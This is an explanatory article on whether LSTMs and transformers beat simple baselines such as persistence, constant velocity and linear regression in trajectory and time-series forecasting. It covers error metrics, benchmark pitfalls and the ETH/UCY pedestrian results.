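# Do deep sequence models beat simple baselines in trajectory and time-series forecasting?

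## What is being predicted, by which models, and how is the error measured?

Trajectory forecasting predicts where a moving person or vehicle will be over the next few seconds, based on past positions. Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a measured quantity, such as electricity use, road traffic or an exchange rate, from its past values. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need trajectory forecasts to plan paths around people. Grid operators and retailers need time-series forecasts to decide how much power or stock to have ready.

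Researchers now mostly use deep sequence models for both trajectory and time-series forecasting. These are neural networks that read a sequence of past values and predict later ones. The main families are recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the best known, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. More elaborate models should outperform simple methods, called baselines, but whether they do is not obvious. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, reported that a rule with no training could outperform leading neural networks at predicting how pedestrians move. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, reported that a single linear layer could outperform transformers. Judging these claims requires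 knowing exactly what the models predict and how researchers score them.

### Two prediction tasks

In the trajectory task, the data are positions on the ground, p(t) = (x(t), y(t)), in metres. The model receives the most recent observed positions (the history window) and predicts the positions that follow (the horizon). The usual setting for pedestrians, which Schöller and colleagues also used, has one position every 0.4 seconds, a history window of 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and a horizon of 12 (4.8 seconds). Their recordings show 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, on university campuses and in walking areas. A window of 20 positions slides along each track one step at a time, so one person supplies many overlapping examples.

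Each model was trained on four scenes and tested on a fifth that was absent from its training data, and this was repeated until every scene had served once as the test. Some models use the tracks of neighbouring people or an image of the surroundings as well as the track of the person whose path is being predicted. The simplest baselines use only that person's track.

In the numerical task, the data are values y(1), y(2), …, y(t), often for many series at once. For example, Zeng and colleagues used a dataset of the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers over three years. Forecast horizons on such data are long, from 96 to 720 steps, or four to thirty days for hourly values.

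Here the data are normally split by time. The model trains on the earliest part, its developers choose settings using a later validation part, and the last part is the test set. The forecast origin is the point from which a forecast starts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, distinguish a fixed origin from a rolling one, which moves forward through the test period, with a new forecast made from each position. With one series and a fixed origin, there is only one forecast for each step of the horizon, so one unusual fortnight can determine which model scores best. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 origins for datasets with few series.

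### The baselines as formulas

Write t for the present, h for the number of steps ahead, H for the horizon, and put a hat on predicted values. The persistence forecast repeats the last observed value at every step:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point of the last season. If a season has m steps,

ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − k·m), where k is h/m rounded up to a whole number.

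The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* gives the example of using last Wednesday's value as the forecast for next Wednesday. The forecaster must choose m, the number of time steps in the repeating cycle. Hourly electricity use has both a daily cycle (m = 24) and a weekly one (m = 168). With m = 24, the forecast for Monday morning copies Sunday morning. As a rule of thumb, the chapter suggests using the stronger cycle.

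For a moving person the counterpart of persistence is the constant-velocity model, which repeats the latest displacement, Δ = p(t) − p(t−1):

p̂(t+h) = p(t) + h·Δ

It needs two positions and does no smoothing, so measurement noise goes straight into the forecast. An error of 5 cm in Δ becomes 60 cm after 12 steps. The constant-acceleration model uses three positions. It takes the change between the last two displacements, a = Δ − [p(t−1) − p(t−2)], and adds it again at every step, which gives

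p̂(t+h) = p(t) + h·Δ + ½·h·(h+1)·a

The last term grows with the square of the horizon, so an error of 1 cm in *a* becomes 78 cm after 12 steps, and the model forecasts a sprint from a brief increase in pace.

The remaining baseline does involve training. A linear forecaster makes each predicted value a weighted sum of past values. With the last L values stacked in a column x,

ŷ = W·x + b

where W is a table of weights with H rows and L columns, and b holds one constant for each future step. A history window of 336 hours and a horizon of 96 call for 32,256 weights. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors over all training examples as small as possible, and this problem has an exact solution. Put the training windows side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with an added row of ones to take care of b, and the matching future values in a matrix Y. Then, provided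 the inverse exists,

[W b] = Y·Xᵀ·(X·Xᵀ)⁻¹

*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) shows that several named linear models are equivalent to this same regression or a lightly constrained form of it. DLinear splits the history x into a moving average D·x and a remainder x − D·x, applies separate weights C and B to the two parts, and adds the results. The sum, B·(x − D·x) + C·D·x, equals (B − B·D + C·D)·x, so DLinear also applies a single weight table to the history, and setting B = C = A gives any table A. NLinear subtracts the last value before the weighted sum and adds it back afterwards. The resulting weights in each row must therefore sum to one, so shifting the whole history up by ten shifts the forecast up by ten.

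The untrained rules are special cases of the linear forecaster. Persistence puts a weight of 1 on the latest value and 0 on everything else. For a forecast h steps ahead, constant velocity puts a weight of 1 + h on each coordinate of the latest position and −h on the same coordinate of the one before. The seasonal naive forecast puts its single weight of 1 on the value from the same point in the last observed season, which the linear forecaster can do if its history window covers a full season. An unconstrained least-squares fit therefore never has a larger squared error than these rules on its own training data. It can have a larger error on test data, because weights that suit one period or place may not suit another.

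### How an LSTM and a transformer read the past

A recurrent network processes the history one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new state, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, from the previous state and the latest input. The network computes the forecast from the state after the last observed step, which is all it has retained of the past.

An LSTM adds control over what stays in the state. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and its own previous output. The update is

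c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Here c is the state, the forget gate f sets how much of the old state survives, g is candidate new content, and the input gate i sets how much of it enters. A further gate controls how much of the state passes to the output. For a pedestrian, one entry might come to hold something like walking speed, though nobody assigns these roles. Training adjusts the weights inside the gates until the prediction error on the training data stops falling.

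The state also limits how far back an LSTM can use information. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35 per cent of an entry remains after ten steps and almost nothing after a hundred. The training signal shrinks in a similar way as it passes back through the same steps. This is the vanishing-gradient problem, which Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) name in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* as the main reason recurrent networks handle short-term dependence better than long-term dependence.

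A transformer turns each past step (or a short run of steps) into a vector and uses attention to combine information from all the vectors directly, instead of passing it along a chain. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. For each pair of steps i and j, a scaled score measures how well the query of step i matches the key of step j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the new vector for step i is the weighted sum of all the values. A step from a week ago can therefore get as much weight as the most recent one if its key matches the query equally well. Stacked layers repeat the operation, and a final layer produces the forecast.

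Attention, like the linear forecaster, forms a weighted sum over the past. The linear forecaster's weight on "24 hours ago" stays fixed after training, while attention computes new weights for each input. One drawback is that basic attention compares all pairs of steps, 112,896 of them for a history of 336. Another is that it ignores order, so shuffling the past steps doesn't change the weighted sum. Designers therefore add a position code to each vector. Zeng and colleagues argue that some information about order is still lost, and that this hurts more with bare numbers than with words, which carry meaning of their own.

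### One step at a time, or the whole horizon at once

Any of these models can forecast H steps in two ways. In iterated prediction, the model predicts one step, treats that prediction as an observation, and predicts the next. In direct multi-step prediction, it outputs all H values together.

Errors accumulate in iterated prediction. A network that makes every stride 2 cm too long is 24 cm off after 12 steps, and the error can grow faster than this because the network's later inputs are its own slightly wrong outputs. Many LSTMs are trained with "teacher forcing", in which the input is always the true previous position, so their training doesn't teach them to correct for their own errors. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated predictions vary less from one training sample to another. They recommend iterated prediction for short horizons when a very accurate one-step model is available, and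 direct prediction when the horizon is long or such a model is hard to get. Recurrent networks usually predict step by step, while the linear forecaster above predicts directly, so comparing them tests prediction strategies as well as architectures.

### Measuring the error of a path

Two distances are standard. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean straight-line distance between predicted and true positions over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step:

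ADE = (1/H) · Σ ‖p̂(t+h) − p(t+h)‖, summed over h = 1, …, H

FDE = ‖p̂(t+H) − p(t+H)‖

Suppose a camera records a pedestrian at (0, 0) and, 0.4 seconds later, at (0.5, 0). The pedestrian has moved half a metre, at 1.25 metres per second. The pedestrian then curves left at the same speed, but the constant-velocity model predicts a straight line. The table covers the next four steps, or 1.6 seconds, and adds a second prediction that turns left immediately, moving by (0.4, 0.3) at each step.

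| Step | True position | Constant velocity | Error (m) | Left-hand guess | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.98, 0.14) | (1.0, 0) | 0.14 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.18 |
| 2 | (1.38, 0.44) | (1.5, 0) | 0.46 | (1.3, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| 3 | (1.68, 0.84) | (2.0, 0) | 0.90 | (1.7, 0.9) | 0.06 |
| 4 | (1.82, 1.32) | (2.5, 0) | 1.48 | (2.1, 1.2) | 0.30 |

The constant-velocity path has an ADE of 0.75 m and an FDE of 1.48 m. The left-hand guess has an ADE of 0.18 m and an FDE of 0.30 m. A mirror-image guess to the right, moving by (0.4, −0.3) at each step, has an ADE of 1.44 m and an FDE of 2.54 m.

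If a model submits all three paths (straight, left and right), best-of-N scoring keeps only the one closest to the true path, so the model's ADE is 0.18 m, about a quarter of the constant-velocity error. The model gets this score without identifying the left turn as more likely than the other two paths. Single-guess scoring requires choosing one path before seeing the true one. Choosing among the three at random gives an expected ADE of 0.79 m, slightly worse than the constant-velocity prediction.

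Allowing several guesses makes sense because people in the same position may take different paths. If half the people at a fork go left and half go right, the single path with the smallest expected squared error runs down the middle, where nobody walks. A model that predicts both branches describes the situation better, but the recording contains only the branch that one person took. Researchers commonly allow N = 20 guesses and usually take the best ADE and the best FDE separately, so the two may come from different guesses. Finet and colleagues warn that with a large N, even a model that scatters its guesses evenly can reach a low error, and the choice of N can change how models rank.

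### Measuring the error of a numerical series

Series come in different units and sizes, so an average error of 10 matters much less for a series that hovers around 1,000 than for one that hovers around 1. A common remedy is to standardise each series before scoring by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. The mean squared error (MSE) is then the average of the squared differences between forecast and truth on this scale. A forecast that always gave the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. An MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of half a standard deviation.

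Many papers report mean absolute error (MAE) alongside mean squared error (MSE), and the two can disagree about which forecast is better. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. Suppose a spare part sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 units over five days. A constant forecast of 0, the median, has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 20, while a constant forecast of 2, the mean, has an MAE of 3.2 and an MSE of 16.

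Another way to remove the units is to divide by the error of a naive forecast. Doing so step by step is risky, since the naive forecast is sometimes almost exactly right and the ratio explodes. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by an average over the training data instead. The result is the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = (mean of |y − ŷ| over the horizon) / (mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the training data)

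MASE divides a model's mean absolute error in the test by the mean absolute error of a naive forecast in training. The naive forecast repeats the value from m steps earlier, so it is one-step persistence when m = 1 and the seasonal naive forecast when m is the length of the season. Because the two errors come from different periods, a model with a MASE below 1 can still have a larger test error than the naive forecast. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast was off by 20 kilowatt-hours on average in training and a model is off by 15 in the test, which gives the model a MASE of 0.75. If the test weeks were calm and the seasonal naive forecast was off by only 12 in them, its MASE is 0.60, and it was more accurate than the model.

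The skill score avoids this trap by comparing both methods on the same test data:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

A skill score of zero means the model's error equals the baseline's, 0.25 means its error is a quarter lower, and a negative score means its error is higher. The electricity model above has a skill of 1 − 15/12 = −0.25. To combine many tasks, Shchur and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios and subtract it from 1. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another therefore has a skill of zero, whereas an ordinary average of the ratios would give −0.25. They also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model has the lower error, regardless of the size of the difference.

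Some models predict a range instead of a single number, for instance by giving a value that the truth should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss scores such a forecast by weighting overestimates and underestimates differently. At the 90 per cent level, a forecast one unit too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is one unit too high.

### What it means to beat a baseline

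For the curving pedestrian, measured skill depends heavily on the baseline and the scoring method, even though the paths stay the same. A persistence forecast, which leaves the pedestrian standing at (0.5, 0), has an ADE of 1.20 m, so constant velocity has a skill of 0.38 against it. The three-guess model has a skill of 0.76 against constant velocity under best-of-three scoring, but −0.06 if one guess has to be drawn at random. A claim that a model "beats the baseline" is therefore incomplete without the baseline, the metric and the number of guesses. The baseline also has to fit the data. On hourly electricity use, persistence carries the midnight value through the next day, so beating it means little.

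The absolute size of a model's lead also matters. Reducing an ADE of 0.40 m by 10% is a gain of 4 cm, and Finet and colleagues question rankings that rest on differences of a few centimetres, given the noise in the sensors. The origin of the test data matters too. A lead in scenes that resemble the training scenes may not carry over to a new street. Pretrained forecasters are trained on large collections of public series, which may include the test series, a form of leakage.

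Finally, a model's lead can depend on which tasks a benchmark happens to include. Shchur and colleagues check for this with a bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks with replacement from their original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the skill of one model against another. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. If that range includes zero, a different selection of tasks could have eliminated the lead. The range does not account for randomness in training, which makes the same network give somewhat different forecasts when it is retrained from a different random start.

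## When is a straight line or the last value already close to the best possible forecast?

Some series contain no information about the future beyond their last value or two. A simple rule is then the best forecast available, and no amount of training data will produce a better one. For persistence the standard case is the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step:

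y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1)

The steps e have variance σ², and their expected value is zero whatever happened before. Let f be any forecast of y(t+h) computed from the past, whether by a rule or by a large network. With E for the expected value, its squared error is

E[(y(t+h) − f)²] = h·σ² + E[(f − y(t))²]

The first term is the variance of the h future steps, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is zero only if f = y(t), which is the persistence forecast. The steps don't have to be independent for this to hold. Large steps may tend to follow large steps, as they do in financial markets, provided their average stays at zero. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) uses the same argument for asset returns, but treats the random walk as a benchmark to beat, not as a fact about markets.

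Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, examines the dollar-euro exchange rate on 2,669 days between 1999 and 2009. Daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 and no significant correlation with earlier changes. In a random walk, the expected forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, so here it reaches 0.035 after 20 trading days. Nau adds that genuine random walks almost always show interesting-looking patterns. A flexible model could fit these patterns even though they don't help it forecast.

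A model can still beat persistence on a random walk by luck. Suppose it shifts each one-step forecast up or down at random by a tenth of σ. Over 100 test steps, it has a 31 per cent chance of a lower squared error than persistence. If someone tries ten such models, the chance that at least one beats persistence is over 97 per cent. This is why *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) fixed its analysis plan before testing many models and input variants.

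Few series are exact random walks, and for a series that is only close to one, the gap between persistence (repeating the last value) and the best forecast depends on the horizon. Take a series that drifts back towards its mean, y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + e(t+1), with φ between 0 and 1 and values measured from the mean. The best forecast h steps ahead is φ^h·y(t), and its skill score against persistence, in squared error, is (1 − φ^h)/2. With φ = 0.95, that is 2.5 per cent one step ahead, where persistence is nearly unbeatable, and 35 per cent at 24 steps, where persistence is poor.

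The seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each value equals the one a season earlier plus noise, as *Low-hanging fruit* notes. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated a closely related process with a drifting 12-step pattern and used it to test TimesFM-3, a pretrained transformer from Google with 330 million parameters. The seasonal naive forecast had a lower MASE, at 1.01 to 1.05 depending on the length of the series, compared with 1.12 to 1.32 for TimesFM-3. However, the researchers gave the seasonal naive forecast the correct season length, while TimesFM-3 had to infer it.

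### Constant velocity and wandering speed

For a moving person, the equivalent of a random walk in position would be aimless jitter. A better description is that the displacement per step changes a little at random: Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + e(t+1). Adding up the displacements gives

p(t+h) = p(t) + h·Δ(t) + h·e(t+1) + (h−1)·e(t+2) + … + e(t+h)

Every e on the right lies in the future and has an expected value of zero, so the best forecast is p(t) + h·Δ(t), the constant-velocity model. The proof is the same as for persistence.

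The unavoidable error grows much faster, though, because an early change of velocity affects every later position. If q is the standard deviation of each change, the variance after h steps is q²·h(h+1)(2h+1)/6, or 650q² after 12 steps. With q = 2 cm, the best possible forecast is typically off by 51 cm in each coordinate after 4.8 seconds, so a half-metre error is not evidence that a better model exists. Real pedestrians have destinations and avoid one another, which makes their changes of velocity partly predictable, and a network can improve on a straight line only by predicting that part.

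Persistence and constant velocity are both linear forecasters. Constant velocity gives the last position a fixed weight of 1+h and the one before it a fixed weight of −h. A trained linear layer can therefore learn either rule when that rule is best, which helps explain why single linear layers have been hard for transformers to beat on benchmarks.

### What noisy positions cost

So far the positions have been exact. If each recorded coordinate has an independent error of standard deviation s, the weights 1+h and −h multiply those errors, and the predicted position has a standard deviation of

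s·√((1+h)² + h²)

For s = 5 cm and h = 12, this error is 0.88 m, even if the pedestrian walks in a perfectly straight line.

Fitting a straight line to the last n positions by least squares reduces the damage. The standard deviation becomes

s·√(1/n + 12·(h + (n−1)/2)² / (n(n²−1)))

which gives 0.88 m again for two points, 0.30 m for four and 0.12 m for eight. The catch is that a position from nearly three seconds ago then influences the estimated velocity, and the person may have changed speed since.

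A Kalman filter handles this more gradually. It keeps running estimates of position and velocity, projects the position one step forward, and corrects both estimates by a fraction of the difference between the projection and the new measurement. When the measurements are noisier relative to the real changes in velocity, the fraction is smaller and old positions affect the estimates for longer. If the motion follows the process above and the two variances are known, no other linear method has a lower expected squared error.

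The table gives the standard deviation of the error in one coordinate after 12 steps for the three methods on that process, with q = 2 cm. The Kalman figures are for a long track.

| Method | Position noise 5 cm | Position noise 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Last two positions | 102 cm | 54 cm |
| Line through eight positions | 64 cm | 63 cm |
| Kalman filter | 60 cm | 53 cm |
| Exact present position and velocity | 51 cm | 51 cm |

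On clean tracks, the two-point rule is nearly optimal. With 5 cm of noise, its error is 1.7 times the filter's, so a network that beats it on such data may have learned only to smooth the noise.

In numerical series, too, if noise obscures a random walk, an average of past values with weights that decline with age forecasts better than the last value. The corresponding model is the IMA(1,1), in which each change equals a new shock minus a fraction of the previous shock. Franses (2019) argues that the IMA(1,1) is a better benchmark than the random walk in many cases.

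### Why adding acceleration usually makes things worse

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), a trajectory planner for drones, predicts an obstacle's future positions using constant velocity only, even though it also estimates the obstacle's acceleration. Its Kalman filter includes acceleration when estimating current motion because that captures people stopping or turning.

The reason is that acceleration errors grow faster than velocity errors when no new measurements correct them. An error δv in velocity produces a position error of δv·t, whereas an error δa in acceleration produces ½·δa·t². After 4.8 seconds, an error of 0.1 m/s in velocity becomes 0.48 m, and one of 0.1 m/s² in acceleration becomes 1.15 m. The acceleration error also tends to be large from the start, because acceleration is estimated from differences of differences between noisy positions. For the three-point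 rule from the previous section, the weights at 12 steps are 91, −168 and 78. With 5 cm of position noise, the forecast has a standard deviation of 10.3 m, compared with 0.88 m for constant velocity.

If velocity is a random walk, the constant-acceleration rule does badly even with perfect measurements. The latest acceleration has no bearing on the next, yet the rule multiplies it by 78. With q = 2 cm, the typical error is 1.64 m, compared with 0.51 m for constant velocity. Constant acceleration works well only when accelerations last, as when a car brakes steadily for several seconds, or when the horizon is much shorter.

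### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe this trade-off by imagining the same model trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the gap between the model's average forecast and the best possible one. Variance measures how much its forecasts vary from one training sample to the next. Expected squared error is the unpredictable noise plus the squared bias plus the variance.

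An untrained rule has no variance in this sense, because there is nothing to retrain. All of its avoidable error is bias, which is small where the data resemble a random walk. A linear forecaster can remove the bias, but each weight it estimates adds some error. As a rule of thumb, fitting k weights to n examples raises the one-step squared error by about k/n of the noise variance. For 337 parameters (a history of 336 hours and a constant) and a year of hourly data, that's 4 per cent. With 1,000 examples, it is a third or more. Neural networks have far more parameters, but their training procedures limit the added error in ways this formula doesn't capture.

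A simple forecast can beat a model of the right type when there is too little data to identify that model. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from an exponential-smoothing process with a 12-step season and gave the forecasting methods only two full cycles. AutoETS, which searches the family of exponential-smoothing models containing the true one, had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. AutoETS penalises extra parameters to reduce variance, and on series this short it never selected a seasonal model, which kept variance down but introduced a very large bias.

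More data of the same kind reduces variance but does not help if the test data differ from the training data. Suppose a series hovered around 100 during training, with φ = 0.9, and then settles around 130. After a value of 130, a forecaster that learned to return to the old mean predicts 127 one step ahead and about 102 after 24 steps. Persistence predicts 130 at both horizons. Its one-step errors add up to the last value minus the first, so on any series that stays within bounds, their average shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. *Random walk forecasts of stationary processes have low bias* documents this low average error, which it calls bias, for series that are not random walks. NLinear is partly protected in the same way, because its forecast moves up or down with the level of the history. A more flexible network has this protection only if its designers build it in or the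 training data contain such shifts.

### A theorem about attention

None of this is specific to transformers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, tried to show that attention has a limitation that is specific to it. "In-context" means that the model must infer how a series behaves from the history window, without updating its weights.

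Their data come from autoregressive processes, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus noise:

x(t+1) = ρ₁·x(t) + … + ρₚ·x(t−p+1) + e(t+1)

The theorem applies only to stable processes, in which shocks fade over time, so it does not cover random walks. The transformer is simplified to attention layers only, without softmax or the feedforward layers that normally sit between them. It receives the history as overlapping windows of p+1 values, with an empty slot in the last window for the forecast.

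With one layer, the forecast reduces to bᵀ·C·A·x. Here x holds the last p values, and C is a table of average products of values at different lags, calculated from the history. Training sets b and A. The theorem compares the best choice of b and A with the best fixed linear forecaster:

lowest attention MSE ≥ lowest linear MSE + ρᵀ·G(n)·ρ

For any finite history of length n, the added term is positive unless all the coefficients ρ are zero. For Gaussian noise, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The table C varies by chance from one stretch of history to another, and multiplying by it carries that variation into the forecast, while the linear forecaster's weights don't vary. As the history grows, C stabilizes and the two forecasts can become the same.

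In experiments on simulated series of 50,000 values, attention never beat least squares, though longer histories and more layers (up to five) narrowed the gap. Zhou and colleagues also show that when the model feeds its own predictions back in, its forecasts shrink to the mean. The optimal forecast for a stable process also shrinks to the mean, so the shrinkage itself is not a fault, but attention's errors grow large sooner.

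If the best possible forecast is linear, no model of any kind can beat the best linear one. This almost trivial point is the only part of the result that carries over fully to real transformers. The strict gap applies to one layer of simplified attention. The only evidence for ordinary softmax attention is an experiment with a single layer, which did slightly better than the simplified version but still did not beat least squares.

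The comparison is also limited because it fixes the coefficients ρ. The linear forecaster can build them into its weights, so having to infer them from the history is only a disadvantage. If instead half the series follow x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + e(t+1) and the other half have −0.9 in place of 0.9, the best single set of linear weights leaves an MSE of 34 per cent of the series' variance, however long its window. Given a long history, even the simplified attention layer can infer which sign applies and approach 19 per cent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes how attention can do this, for instance by imitating gradient descent on the series' own least-squares problem. A linear model refitted to each series would do as well.

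Simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues give some idea of how a full transformer performs when it has to adapt in this way. On simple autoregressive series, TimesFM-3 was at least as accurate as AutoARIMA, an automatic search through classical linear models, at all four series lengths from 24 to 200 values. One reason is that choosing the model's structure from 24 values raised AutoARIMA's error by 10 to 14 per cent. When the researchers supplied the true structure and left only the coefficients to estimate, the classical model beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations of process and length. The margin was about 5 per cent on the simplest process with 24 values.

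## Why did constant velocity beat neural networks on the standard pedestrian benchmark?

The standard benchmark for pedestrian prediction, ETH/UCY, consists of five recorded scenes and is named after the two datasets they come from. All 155 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Finet and colleagues selected for their review report results on it. When Schöller and colleagues ran the constant-velocity model on these scenes, its average error was lower than that of every network they compared it with, whether the models were allowed one guess or twenty. Scores published by 2018 had suggested that neural networks were much more accurate than simple rules.

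### The claims of 2016 to 2018

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) gave every pedestrian an LSTM and let neighbouring LSTMs exchange information. The model lays a grid over the area around a person, adds up the LSTM states of everyone in each cell, and feeds the result into that person's LSTM at the next step. In principle, this lets a forecast take account of someone approaching. The reported ADE was 0.27 m and the FDE 0.61 m, compared with 0.53 m and 0.97 m for a "linear" baseline, which was an off-the-shelf Kalman filter. In the abstract, Alahi and colleagues put the improvement over earlier methods at more than 42 per cent. Without the exchange between neighbours, the LSTM had an FDE of 0.98 m, no better than the Kalman filter, so the reported lead in FDE came entirely from neighbour information.

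Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce these figures in *Social GAN*. Their retrained Social LSTM had errors of 0.72 m and 1.54 m, slightly worse than a plain LSTM's 0.70 m and 1.52 m. They note that the original model was also trained on simulated crowds, which they did not use.

Social GAN is a generative adversarial network. One network, the generator, predicts paths, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. During training, the generator produces several paths for each scene, and one part of its loss counts only the path closest to the real one, which favors varied predictions. With best-of-20 scoring, Social GAN had an ADE of 0.58 m and an FDE of 1.18 m. A version trained without that part of the loss and scored on a single prediction had an ADE of 0.74 m and an FDE of 1.54 m, worse than the plain LSTM.

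Gupta and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, which had an average ADE of 0.79 m and an FDE of 1.59 m. But it beat every network on Hotel, a scene filmed from above a street. The regression scored 0.39 m and 0.72 m there, while the best network scored 0.67 m and 1.37 m, even with 20 guesses.

Results from a separate competition, TrajNet, had already cast doubt on the more elaborate models. TrajNet combined tracks from ETH, UCY and other recordings and scored one forecast per track. Becker, Hug and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark*, entered RED, a small recurrent network that uses no information about neighbours. It reads the past displacements with a single LSTM layer and outputs all 12 future positions at once, as offsets from the last observed position.

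On TrajNet, RED had an ADE of 0.364 m and an FDE of 1.229 m, compared with 0.429 m and 1.359 m for linear interpolation and 0.675 m and 2.098 m for the best Social LSTM entry. So a neural network could beat linear interpolation, by 15 per cent in ADE, but Social LSTM did worse than linear interpolation on both measures. A later version of RED was the best published entry until *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020).

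### The 2019 comparison

Schöller and colleagues trained a plain LSTM, a feedforward network with two small hidden layers, a linear regression and their own reimplementation of RED in the usual ETH/UCY setting, using each scene in turn as the test set. For SR-LSTM, a network that passes messages between neighbouring pedestrians, they copied the published scores. Every model in this table made one prediction per trajectory. The last column is the average ADE over the four scenes other than Hotel.

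| Model | ADE on Hotel (m) | Average ADE (m) | Average FDE (m) | ADE without Hotel (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| RED | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Feedforward network | 1.59 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.95 | 0.84 | 2.11 | 0.81 |
| Plain LSTM | 2.91 | 0.99 | 2.08 | 0.51 |

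Constant velocity had the lowest average error, but nearly all of its lead over RED came from the Hotel scene. On the other four scenes, the two models' ADEs differed by at most 2 cm, and RED's average FDE was marginally lower. The plain LSTM's very high average error also came mostly from Hotel. On the ETH scene, the LSTM beat constant velocity, with an ADE of 0.54 m compared with 0.58 m.

To compare constant velocity with models that make 20 guesses, Schöller and colleagues kept the walking speed fixed and turned the direction by a random angle, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. For someone walking at 1.25 m/s, a 25-degree turn moves the predicted end point by about 2.6 m. With best-of-20 scoring, this rule had an ADE of 0.28 m and an FDE of 0.56 m, compared with 0.32 m and 0.60 m for Social GAN. The random angles cut constant velocity's ADE by 28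 per cent without any learning.

Social GAN beat constant velocity on three of the five scenes. Without Hotel, the two have almost the same ADE, about 0.30 m, and Social GAN has the lower FDE (0.55 m versus 0.61 m). *TrajEvo* (2025), which uses a language model to design prediction rules, still ranked constant velocity with sampling second among rule-based methods on this benchmark, though the best networks do better with 20 guesses.

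The comparisons with SR-LSTM and SoPhie are less reliable because their figures came from their own papers, whereas Schöller and colleagues ran constant velocity, RED and a downloaded version of Social GAN on the same test tracks. SoPhie, a generative network like Social GAN, scored 0.54 m and 1.15 m under best-of-20 scoring. The test set used by Schöller and colleagues included tracks with as few as two future positions. Forecasts over such short stretches have smaller errors, so the same model would have larger errors on a test set with only full 12-step tracks. This may partly explain why the downloaded Social GAN scored 0.32 m when its paper reports 0.58 m, although Schöller and colleagues also describe the downloaded model as an improved version.

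Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019) found in *SR-LSTM* that the ETH scene's video is sped up, so 0.4 seconds correspond to 6 frames, not the 10 that Social GAN used. With 10 frames per step, a forecast meant to cover 4.8 seconds covered 8. Correcting this lowered the average ADE of a plain LSTM from 0.63 m to 0.55 m, a bigger change than the gap between constant velocity and RED.

Copied figures have continued to make comparisons unreliable. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports single-guess errors of 0.29 m and 0.51 m, well below those of constant velocity. But its table of single-guess results also lists errors of 0.44 m and 0.75 m for an older network, Social-STGCNN, and these are almost exactly the best-of-N errors reported for that network elsewhere.

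### Learned scene habits

Schöller and colleagues gave three explanations for why the networks did worse than constant velocity, and the first accounts for the Hotel result. Most people in Hotel walk vertically in the recording's coordinates, whereas most people in the other four scenes walk horizontally. A network trained on those four can learn to predict horizontal movement, which is wrong for most people in Hotel. If its inputs are absolute positions, it can also learn that people at certain coordinates head in certain directions, which doesn't help in a new scene.

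They tested this by training the feedforward network and RED in three ways, using the same number of training tracks each time. In the first, the networks received absolute positions. In the second, they received displacements between successive positions, so they could no longer link places to directions. The third added a random rotation to each training track, which removed the preference for horizontal movement.

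| Training inputs | Feedforward, ADE on Hotel (m) | Feedforward, average ADE / FDE (m) | RED, average ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.59 | 0.74 / 1.48 | 0.79 / 1.49 |
| Displacements | 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.92 |
| Displacements and rotations | 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.86 |

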